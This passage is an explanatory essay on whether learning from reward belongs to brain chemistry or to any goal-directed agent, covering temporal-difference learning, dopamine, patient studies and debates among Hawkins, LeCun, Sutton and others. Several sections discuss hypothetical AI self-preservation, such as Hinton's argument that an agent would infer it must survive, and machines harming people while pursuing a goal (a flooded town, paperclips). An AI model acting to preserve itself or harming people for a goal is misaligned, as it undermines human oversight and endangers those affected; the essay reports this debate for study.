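# Is Learning from Reward a Product of Brain Chemistry or a General Feature of Goal-Directed Agents?

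## What do reward, value and goal mean in a brain and in a program?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving behaviour by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and changes so that higher scores become more likely. Computer scientists train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same equations to describe how animals learn. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) say that the underlying principles apply to both biological and artificial systems.

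People draw opposite conclusions from that overlap. Some think reward and wanting are products of animal evolution that an intelligent machine could do without. Others think anything that pursues a goal has to treat some outcomes as better than others, whatever it is made of. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "reward", which has a narrow technical sense and several looser ones.

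### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses the example of a bird looking for worms. The bird starts in some situation, such as a particular field in the morning, and either digs or flies to another field. Its situation then changes, partly because of what it did, and it may or may not have found a worm. As this cycle repeats, the bird can return to a field that was good yesterday or try one it has never visited, so its choices affect both what it eats and what it can learn about.

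The policy is the rule that picks the agent's action. It can be a table with one row per situation in a small program, but in a large one it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's many internal numbers, called weights. An agent can rarely tell what situation it is in from a single observation. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gives the agent an internal state, a running summary of past observations and actions that the policy uses to pick the next action. Some agents also have a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action.

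Reward is a number that scores what has just happened, and a learning rule uses it to change behaviour. Jensen's main test case is a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of +50, walking off the cliff gives −100, and every other step gives −1, so longer routes to the goal earn a lower total. The program isn't given a route and has to find one from these rewards.

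Textbooks differ on where the reward number comes from. In the usual mathematical set-up the environment supplies it, but Murphy also describes an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. For a program, the difference is mostly in how the system is described. It matters more for an animal, because the environment provides food such as worms but no reward number, so any scoring has to happen inside the animal.

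### Return and value

An agent that took the largest immediate reward at every step would do badly at most tasks, since good outcomes often lie behind dull or costly ones. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 now if it comes at the end of a 15-step route and 0.84 if it comes at the end of a 17-step route. The shorter route therefore has a slightly higher value. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0. Setting γ to 1 removes discounting, which works when the task is sure to end.

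Discounting future rewards by a factor γ can represent impatience, which is one reading Jensen lists. It can also represent a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the task ends or changes at each step, or it can serve only to make learning less noisy. Jensen thinks the last reading is closest to practice, because researchers generally score trained agents without discounting. So a γ in the equations does not by itself show that an agent or animal prefers earlier rewards.

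Value is the return expected from a situation, or from an action taken in it, and it depends on the agent's policy as well as the situation. In Jensen's grid, the reward for standing on a square beside the cliff is −1 whether the agent moves at random or follows the best route. But the square has a low value for the agent that moves at random, even when the goal is near, because it often falls off, and a high value for the agent that follows the best route.

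In a program, value-based methods learn the value of each action and then choose the best one. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more probable, and don't need a value estimate. Murphy explains that many of them learn one anyway because subtracting an expected return from the actual return makes the adjustments less erratic.

### How a prediction error changes a value

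Waiting for the full return before learning anything is slow, and in a task that never ends it is impossible. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, avoids the wait. It rests on a simple property of the return: the return from now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next moment. Averaged over what might happen, the same holds for values. If an agent's estimates are correct, then on average

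V(now) = r + γV(next)

While the estimates are still wrong, the two sides differ, and the difference is the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

This is one form of reward prediction error, the difference between the reward or value received and the value expected. A positive δ means that things went better than the estimate, a negative δ that they went worse. The learning rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

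V(now) ← V(now) + η × δ

The learning rate η (eta) sets what fraction of the error is added to the old estimate. The rule corrects one estimate using another, V(next), but the rewards actually received also enter the calculation and gradually make the estimates more accurate. With γ = 0, the rule reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner model, a formula from the psychology of conditioning in which the error is the reward minus the expected reward.

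For example, suppose an animal sees a cue, waits, and then gets juice, which is a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first trial, the cue leads to the wait, which has a value of 0, so there is no error and the cue's value stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the wait rises by half of that, to 0.5.

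On the second trial the cue leads to a wait that is now worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, although no juice has come yet, and the cue's value rises to 0.25. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the wait's value rises to 0.75.

An error also occurs when the cue appears. If cues come at unpredictable times, the moment before a cue keeps a value of 0, so this error equals the cue's current value.

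| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives | Cue's value after the trial | Wait's value after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

The three errors add up to 1 on every trial. Learning moves the surprise earlier without reducing the total. "Surprise" here is only a name for δ, and the arithmetic doesn't require anyone to feel it. After many trials, nearly all of it falls on the cue, and the juice produces almost no error. If the juice then fails to come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In Jensen's simulated agent, the error moves backward in the same way along the path to the goal. Recordings from some dopamine neurons (brain cells that release dopamine) show a similar pattern.

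### Goals, means and ends

A system is goal-directed if it adapts its actions to changing circumstances to bring about certain outcomes. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, splits the knowledge behind such behaviour into two parts. One part consists of beliefs about what leads to what, such as the belief that opening the fridge yields a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The other is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 10 to the chocolate, which is an end, and 0 to the fridge, which is only a means. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 as an action, even though the fridge itself has a reward of 0.

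In animals, a sign of reward can become an end in itself. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no food, so they were working for the cue itself.

Programs can separate goal from skill more cleanly. In one arrangement that Murphy describes, the goal is an input to the policy, so the user can change the goal by changing that input. The reward is 1 when the current situation matches the goal and 0 otherwise. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the separate, much broader and contested claim that every goal amounts to maximising some expected sum of rewards.

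### How developers train language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained by pretraining. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. This reduces an error, but it involves no loop of action and consequence, because the network's guess does not alter the text that follows. Developers then often train the network further by reinforcement learning. The user's request is the situation, the words the model writes are its actions, and a score for the answer is the reward. According to Murphy, the score may come from a second model trained on human judgements, from another AI system's judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The learning rule makes high-scoring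 answers more probable. When the public uses the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed and it receives no score.

### Four things that "reward" can mean

A sentence such as "this system runs on reward" can mean that a signal shaped the system during training, that the system stores an estimate of value, that it ranks outcomes, or that it has a felt or chemical drive. Each can be true without some of the others.

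The training signal is reward in the strict sense. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, renames it "cognition-updater" to try to remove the word's pleasant associations. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, and the robot need not represent the button or aim to have it pressed. Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a world model. In those methods, Turner says, reward is a schedule for changing a network, not a measure of how good an outcome is. This departs from common usage, such as Murphy's introduction of the reward function as a measure of how valuable an action is in a given state.

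A stored estimate of value is something inside the system that predicts the return, such as an entry in a table or a pattern of neural activity. Policy-based training can work without one. When one exists, it can be out of date. Rigoli reports a study by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed one group until it was full and let both groups press the lever, which now gave nothing. The two groups pressed equally often. The full rats stopped only after food had again followed their presses for a few trials. They had never eaten this food when full, and until they did, they kept acting on the value they had learned while hungry.

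A preference ordering ranks outcomes as better, worse or equal without needing numbers. A utility function represents an agent's preferences, including those over gambles, by assigning a number to each outcome. An observer can often infer a ranking from choices alone. Such a ranking may be only an as-if description, meaning that it fits the behaviour whether or not its terms correspond to anything inside the agent. Some machines do contain an explicit ranking, and it need not be learned from reward. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, compared positions with a scoring formula that its engineers had largely written and tuned themselves.

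A drive is a built-in motive such as hunger, fear or the urge to dominate. In one theory of animal motivation, described in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), drive is the distance between the body's internal state and its optimum, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. Food brings a hungry animal closer to the optimum, so the reward is positive, but it takes an overfed animal further away, so the reward is negative. In this theory reward depends on drive, whereas an engineer can write a program's reward with no bodily need behind it.

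Even within drives, the chemistry that makes an animal pursue a reward can be separate from the feeling of enjoying it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions central to reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they made the normal facial movements of enjoyment when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Pursuit can also occur without enjoyment. Cocaine users in one experiment could press one button for a very low dose and another for saline. They said both were worthless, but still pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking. Facial movements are indirect evidence of pleasure in a rat, but Robinson and Berridge also report that Parkinson's patients,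 whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and chocolate.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) tentatively matches liking with a learning program's incoming reward, learning with its prediction error, and wanting with its tendency to act. A program can have all three quantities, but whether it feels anything remains an open question.

### The two views

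In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out the biological view. They argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, never the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals instincts for survival and dominance, and AI systems, which did not evolve, do not need them. This claim is about drives. Zador and LeCun expect people to set a machine's goals, which leaves room for a ranking of outcomes, and their argument does not cover training signals or stored values. Someone who concludes from it that machines can do without reward altogether is making a larger claim, which covers drives, rankings of outcomes, training signals and stored values.

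Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, hold the other view. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book, predicts that sufficiently capable AIs will tend to "want" things, meaning that they reliably steer towards certain outcomes and adapt when obstacles appear. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they accept that the human way of desiring may have been a fluke, but they don't think the pursuit of objectives was, and they note that Deep Blue didn't need a human-like passion for chess. They claim that such AIs would act as if they ranked outcomes, without assuming feelings or any particular brain chemistry.

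Researchers disagree about whether ranking outcomes can produce behaviour that looks like a drive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks it can. He argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve whatever people ask of it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo replies in the same article that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, one that has to keep itself going and could fail.

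## Can intelligence be separated from drives?

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, describes the brain in a way that parallels Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal. In his account, the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up about three quarters of the human brain, learns a model of the world, while older parts beneath it supply hunger, fear and sexual desire. If he is right, a machine that copied only the neocortex would understand the world without having any desires.

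### The neocortex as a map

Hawkins explained the theory to the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Jeff Hawkins* (2021). He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, including what things look like, where they are and how they behave. For example, he had never opened the water bottle in front of him, but he expected the cap to make a small sound as the plastic came apart. If the cap had turned the wrong way, the surprise would have drawn his attention and led him to correct the model. He thinks that the neocortex contains about 150,000 columns of cells, that each column builds its own models, and that the columns reach a shared answer through something like a vote.

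A person can plan with such a model by imagining what each action would lead to, but the model does not determine the person's goals. In Hawkins's view, an aggressive person and a kind one could use the same knowledge for opposite purposes.

The argument that intelligent machines would be harmless has three premises: intelligence consists in modelling the world, the neocortex does the modelling, and motives start elsewhere. The third has good experimental support, at least for basic emotions. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain reliably produces states such as fear, rage and an urge to seek things out, and the circuits responsible lie beneath the neocortex. The first premise is a definition, and it leaves out choosing what to do. Hawkins himself says that people learn through movement. To learn the layout of a new house, they have to walk from room to room and open the doors. A map of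 the house can't determine which door they open next, so something else has to.

Hawkins also discussed the risks of AI with the writer Sam Harris (2021), in *The Future of Intelligence*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, Hawkins accepted that AI had risks but denied that they threatened human existence, because machines would have only the brain parts that people gave them. Harris objected that there must be countless ways to stumble into danger with such a complex system.

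One proposal bases the design of a question-answering tool on this anatomy. It adds to Hawkins's argument the premise that the neocortex needs emotional signals to form goals and choose between options. An artificial neocortex without those signals would therefore form no goals of its own. The evidence for this premise is indirect and comes largely from patients whose emotions faded after brain damage and who then made disastrous decisions, although their intellect was mostly intact.

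The premise also creates a problem for the design. If a neocortex can't choose between options without emotional signals, a useful tool needs something to replace them. The proposal gives the tool two permanent goals, learning about the world and answering users' questions, and puts them outside the artificial neocortex. It adds a detector for novelty, a measure of how much the tool's predictions are improving, and a rule for giving up on tasks it can't learn. When the tool can't tell which option is preferable, it asks the user. Such a machine would have no fear or hunger, but it would still treat some outcomes as better than others.

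### Evolution and the urge to dominate

Zador and LeCun reach a similar conclusion by comparing species. In Scientific American they liken intelligence to horns or claws, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants, among the most intelligent animals, live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight. They infer that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

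These observations are informal, but they show that high intelligence can exist without much interest in dominance. A machine might still protect itself, though, as a means to some other goal.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from drives. He thinks people who fear a robot takeover confuse "thinking with wanting". Human reasoning, he argues, is tied to goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat.

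Later in the same essay, Pinker considers the worry that a machine ordered to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town, and he replies that a machine that did this would be stupid. Choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, he says, "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. But a machine can't balance the water level against the lives of the townspeople unless it treats a drowned town as far worse than a low reservoir. It has to use that ranking whether people supply it or the machine works it out from what they probably meant. Pinker's argument therefore separates intelligence from the drives of primates, but it leaves one part of wanting, the comparison of outcomes, inside intelligence.

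### The cost module in LeCun's design

LeCun's 2022 plan for an intelligent machine makes the same distinction in engineering terms. It includes a world model and a "cost module", which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as computing a single number for the agent's level of discomfort. The module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is built in, and training can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a fixed rule of behaviour. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

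In the slides for an April 2022 lecture, LeCun (2022) shows how such an agent plans. It considers a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the situation that each action would lead to. The cost module then scores every predicted situation, and the agent looks for the sequence with the lowest total:

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T)

Here s₀ is the present situation, s₁ the situation after one action, and s_T the last one that the plan covers.

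Suppose a robot can cross a room in two steps over a wet floor or in four steps around it. Each step carries a penalty of 1 for the energy used, and a fall carries a penalty of 20. If the robot's world model gives a 25% chance of a fall on the wet floor, the short route has an expected penalty of 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 7. The long route has a penalty of 4, so the robot goes around. The world model supplies the 25%, but without the penalties the robot would have no reason to prefer either route.

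If the sign is reversed, a cost is a reward and the critic is a stored estimate of value. The slides describe the trainable part as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning. Unlike in the usual arrangement, LeCun's agent can also compute the cost of an imagined situation and choose accordingly before it acts. The intrinsic cost therefore explicitly ranks outcomes as well as providing training signals.

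LeCun told Meta AI that the cost module is where "basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside", and the slides label the intrinsic cost "hard-wired drives and behaviors". VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun’s vision for creating autonomous machines* compares these costs to hunger, thirst, pain and fear in animals. This is consistent with the 2019 essay, which denied only that machines would acquire evolved instincts by themselves. Engineers would choose the contents of the cost module, and they could leave out any urge to dominate. But they would have to choose well, because the agent will pursue low cost even in situations nobody foresaw. An agent that counts damage to itself as a cost has a simple form of self-protection by design.

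In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun still holds the general view. He says that to solve new problems, a machine needs one component to search for answers and another to check whether a proposed answer is good. The Google executive James Manyika asks how this could work in science, where researchers often follow their curiosity and have no fixed objective. LeCun answers that curiosity means predicting how reliable one's own predictions are, then trying actions whose results are uncertain. Babies of about eight months do this when they repeatedly throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. But estimating uncertainty doesn't by itself make a machine act to reduce it. The machine must also treat finding out as worth the effort, which is another way of scoring outcomes. LeCun expects people to go on choosing the overall tasks, much as a supervisor directs a doctoral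 student.

### Does intelligence require a goal?

Richard Sutton starts from the goal and treats a model of the world as one of the tools for reaching it. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't call a system without a goal intelligent, even if it behaves in complicated ways.

Sutton applied this to language models in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a system needs some way to tell whether what it did was right if it is to keep learning from experience. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. But a model that has only learned to continue human text has no right thing to say, he argued, because "there's no goal".

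Patel suggested that such a model does have a goal, which is to predict the next word. Sutton rejected this because predicting a text does not influence it. That is correct for pretraining. Patel then brought up models that solve problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. His objection therefore applies fully only to models that stop at pretraining, and most leading models are trained further.

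Patel's written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. Patel calls imitation reinforcement learning over a very short horizon: each attempt is one word or word fragment long, and the reward depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct one. This fairly describes how the reward changes the network, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the reward never depends on anything the prediction causes.

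Patel's stronger argument is that reinforcement learning can make correct answers more likely only if the model sometimes produces them. A network with random weights would practically never write a working program or a valid proof, so there would be nothing to reward. After pretraining on human text, some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks can then improve it further. Developers began with an imitator and then used reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent with goals. Patel notes that evolution worked in the opposite order, first producing animals that learn from reward, some of which later learned to imitate.

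Patel concedes several of Sutton's criticisms, namely that language models need far more data than people do, depend on human text, and don't keep learning from their work as animals do. He also grants that systems which learn entirely from their own experience may eventually outperform them. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned without them and played better, but Patel points out that AlphaGo was already better than any human.

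Sutton accepts more of the case for separation than his definition suggests. He calls the reward function "arbitrary." For a chess program it might be winning, and for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts. Being intelligent doesn't determine which goal an agent has, as Zador, LeCun and Pinker also say. Sutton also divides an agent into a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of the world, and he says the agent learns the model from what happens after its actions, not from reward.

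What Hawkins calls intelligence is thus roughly one quarter of Sutton's agent, so their disagreement is partly about what the word means and partly about facts. Hawkins's definition suggests that a system could learn a good model of the world without a goal to guide its exploration. Pretraining suggests that a system can learn a great deal this way if people with their own goals have already explored the world and written down what they found. Sutton denies that the result is a real model of the world, because it predicts what a person would say rather than what would happen. Patel replies that a model that can teach him biology, history and computer science must represent the world somehow, whatever process produced it.

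### Values as a guide to what is relevant

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Zador and LeCun that AI systems lack drives, but doesn't think that intelligence can exist without values.

Heylighen traces drives to an organism's need to keep itself alive. An organism continually rebuilds its own components, and it dies if the process stops. Natural selection has therefore equipped it with internal mechanisms that stand in for selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before any poison can kill it. Such mechanisms give the animal a basic distinction between good and bad. A language model doesn't maintain itself in this way. It stops if the power fails, and the data centre's staff keep the electricity on. Its goals come from its users. Heylighen says it has "acquired preferences" from human text and from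 training on human feedback, but no "inherent values".

The argument about intelligence starts from the number of possibilities that any thinker faces. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. No computer could list them all and pick the best, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything from the start. Heylighen argues that values make this possible by marking a few possibilities as worth attention, much as an animal's vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely neglects the background. Language models narrow the possibilities by continuing a text in ways that people would find plausible, and human writing carries human values as well as knowledge.

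Heylighen uses this to reject the idea that a machine could combine great intelligence with any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. On this view, a language model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human bodies as a raw material, because the values it absorbed from text make that continuation far too improbable. A machine that judged everything by a single utility function would lack this filter and be overwhelmed by possibilities.

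The arithmetic supports only part of this. It rules out a machine that examines every possibility, but a machine with a single goal doesn't have to do that. AlphaZero, whose only objective was to win, used a network to score moves and positions and explored only the promising ones. The network had learned to score them from the results of earlier games. A filter for relevance therefore need not contain human values or more than one final goal. Chess and Go are far simpler than the world outside, though, as Heylighen would point out, and a filter for open-ended problems may well need many separate values.

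Heylighen's claim that language models will give ethical answers by default is also too strong. Human writing includes villains, fraud and instructions for crimes, and a prompt can make such text a plausible continuation. Heylighen accepts that developers need safeguards against such prompts. Still, a thinker with limited time needs some way to score its options before it has worked out where they lead. LeCun's critic provides this scoring, which Hawkins's map lacks.

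### Patients who lose the power to start

If thinking and wanting are separate in the human brain, some injuries should remove one and spare the other. Neurologists have reported patients who seem to fit this pattern. Some people almost stop doing anything of their own accord after damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that form loops with the frontal neocortex. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition loss of psychic self-activation. Patients hardly move or speak spontaneously, show little emotion and describe their minds as empty. They can act again for a while when somebody prompts them.

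One such patient was a 60-year-old university professor who had had tiny strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. He had been an energetic man who started work at three in the morning. Tests found high general intelligence, normal concentration and intact memory, and he still managed some of his teaching as a routine. But in seven years he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until he was asked a question, then answered it briefly and well. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he said he had been thinking of nothing.

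He did badly fail one test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. Neurologists usually read such a result as a sign of trouble in the frontal lobes. It needn't mean he had lost interest in success, but it shows that even his thinking was not entirely intact.

In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) measured the response to reward in a similar patient, a 41-year-old man they call KD. Strokes had damaged his globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. His IQ was in the normal range and he was not depressed. But he lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, yet after moving house he never set up his music system.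 He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

In one experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and had to move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The reward started at 150 pence and fell to about 20 pence after a fifth of a second. People need roughly that long to begin an eye movement, so he could earn a large reward only by anticipating the green light. Moving too early cost him 10 pence.

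Healthy volunteers took that gamble on 42% of trials, and half of those attempts succeeded. KD moved early on only 8% of trials, mostly before the green light, and his successful guesses made up 2.2% of trials. The volunteers also guessed more often as the session went on, while KD's rate of guessing did not change. In a second task, the volunteers moved their eyes slightly faster towards a side that paid than towards one that didn't (206 milliseconds versus 219). KD's times were nearly the same for both sides, at 235 and 236 milliseconds.

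An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD began to gamble by moving early. His early movements rose from 14% of trials at the start of the session to 43% at the end. Healthy people who repeated the task without the drug did not change in this way, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the increase. A second drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked better, and he became less apathetic and more sociable. KD is only one patient, but *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports that people with Parkinson's disease are willing to work harder for the same reward when they are on dopamine medication.

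Other evidence suggests that such patients can still appreciate a reward that no longer moves them to act. *Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 patients who had lost self-activation with 13 unmedicated Parkinson's patients. When the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the two groups did equally well. Their skin also reacted similarly to the sight of money, a sign of emotional response. But when the amount they could win depended on how hard they squeezed, only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums. A review, *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describes people with a related problem who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, yet can't begin until somebody tells them to.

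A chatbot that waits for a prompt resembles these patients in one respect. A person who hardly starts anything alone can still use their knowledge and skill for other people's purposes, and the same could be true of a machine. This supports the idea of an AI tool with no projects of its own, but not the idea of intelligence without values, because the patients in the handgrip experiment still responded to money. These cases also don't show that a system could become intelligent without drives, because the professor and KD acquired their knowledge over decades with healthy brains. When KD had to learn a new task from rewards, he didn't improve until he took the drug.

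### When thinking suffers as well

In other patients, reasoning fails along with initiative. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient who had strokes in the right basal ganglia and in the thalamus, a relay station deep on both sides of the brain. The patient lost self-activation, had trouble with planning and mental control, and produced false memories without meaning to deceive. Cases like this might suggest that thinking depends on drive, or only that the damage affected two neighbouring systems.

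Riveros and colleagues could compare these explanations because their patient partly recovered. LD, a 26-year-old man, had a cardiac arrest after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a coma, he spoke and acted only when someone prompted him. He also scored poorly on many tests of thinking, although his reasoning about visual patterns was close to average. If his lack of drive had caused the poor scores, they should have improved as his drive returned.

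His mental abilities mostly did not recover along with his drive. Between 15 and 36 months after the injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He went shopping, chose films to watch and began to dream again. But over the same period his score on a general test of mental function went from 22 to 20, while healthy people average 28. On a memory test, the number of items he recalled without help went from 15 to 13, against a norm of 39. He improved at listing words that begin with a given letter, from 3 to 9, but healthy people manage about 16. He still needed help to plan anything complicated.

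Riveros and colleagues attribute this to the location of the damage. It was worst in the upper part of the basal ganglia, which connects with frontal areas involved in planning, and largely spared the lower part, which is more involved in motivation. They cite two earlier patients who fit the pattern. One had damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus and lost initiative but not mental control, while the other had damage to the upper part and lost mental control but not initiative. Together these cases are better evidence for separate systems than any single case, since they make it harder to argue that one ability is just more fragile than the other.

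The evidence is still thin. LD's brain had been without oxygen, so the injury affected more than one area, and very few comparable patients exist. Apathy also distorts test results, because a person who makes no effort will score badly whatever his ability. LD was so passive at four months that he could complete only part of the first round of tests. Levodopa, which had helped KD, did nothing for him, so a shortage of dopamine can't fully explain the syndrome. For machines, the cases offer only a lesson about design, which is that a component that plans and a component that prompts action can be distinct and can fail separately. The cases can't show whether a planner works well if it has never had the other component.

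### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, do act, but often unwisely. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describe a man known as EVR, whose basic intellectual abilities seemed intact after his injury. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' seating plans, menus and managers, and driving to each one to see how busy it was, yet still be unable to choose where to eat. He also put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, against the advice of family and friends, and went bankrupt.

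EVR could list the features of each restaurant but couldn't turn them into a preference. This seems to illustrate Sutton's point that knowledge without a standard of better and worse doesn't settle what to do. In studies of groups of patients, the impairment is milder. Some patients prefer A to B and B to C, but then C to A, though these effects are small and not every study finds them. Patients' preferences vary more from one occasion to the next than healthy people's do, but they still have a consistent underlying order. Messimeris and colleagues report the hypothesis that the area keeps valuations stable, while other regions can do much of the comparison between options.

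Patients with this damage more consistently have trouble updating values. After eating their fill of one food, they kept choosing the pictures that stood for it. Like Balleine's rats, which kept pressing the lever when full, they acted on a stored value that no longer matched their needs. Even a machine that reasons well could have the same fault.

The two kinds of injury also affect effort differently. People usually respond more vigorously when the reward is larger. Damage to the ventromedial area weakens this effect somewhat, while damage to the lower basal ganglia can abolish it. That fits Hawkins's view that the push to act comes largely from below the neocortex. But the ventromedial area is largely neocortex, and it helps keep values stable and up to date. Hawkins is therefore wrong to assign only modeling to the neocortex and all motivation to older parts of the brain. A machine that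 copied the whole neocortex would also copy some of what the brain uses to judge value.

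## Was reinforcement learning copied from dopamine or found there afterwards?

Computer scientists had been using temporal-difference learning for about a decade when neuroscientists recognised it in recordings of dopamine neurons. The algorithm was therefore not copied from the brain, and a program that uses it to learn from reward is not running a copy of a piece of animal chemistry. Dopamine is still closely linked to reward in the brain. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely resembles the algorithm's error, and levodopa made the patient KD willing to gamble for money again.

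### From puzzle boxes to prediction errors

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn by trial and error to escape from boxes. He proposed the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat actions that had pleasant results and less likely to repeat those that had unpleasant ones. Dudhabhate and Costa treat this rule as the starting point of reinforcement learning, though it doesn't take into account what the animal expected.

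Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that expectation affects learning. He trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this blocking. If learning only required two events to occur close together, the rats should have learned about the second cue too.

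In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into the Rescorla-Wagner model, which in simplified form is

change in V = η × (λ − V_total)

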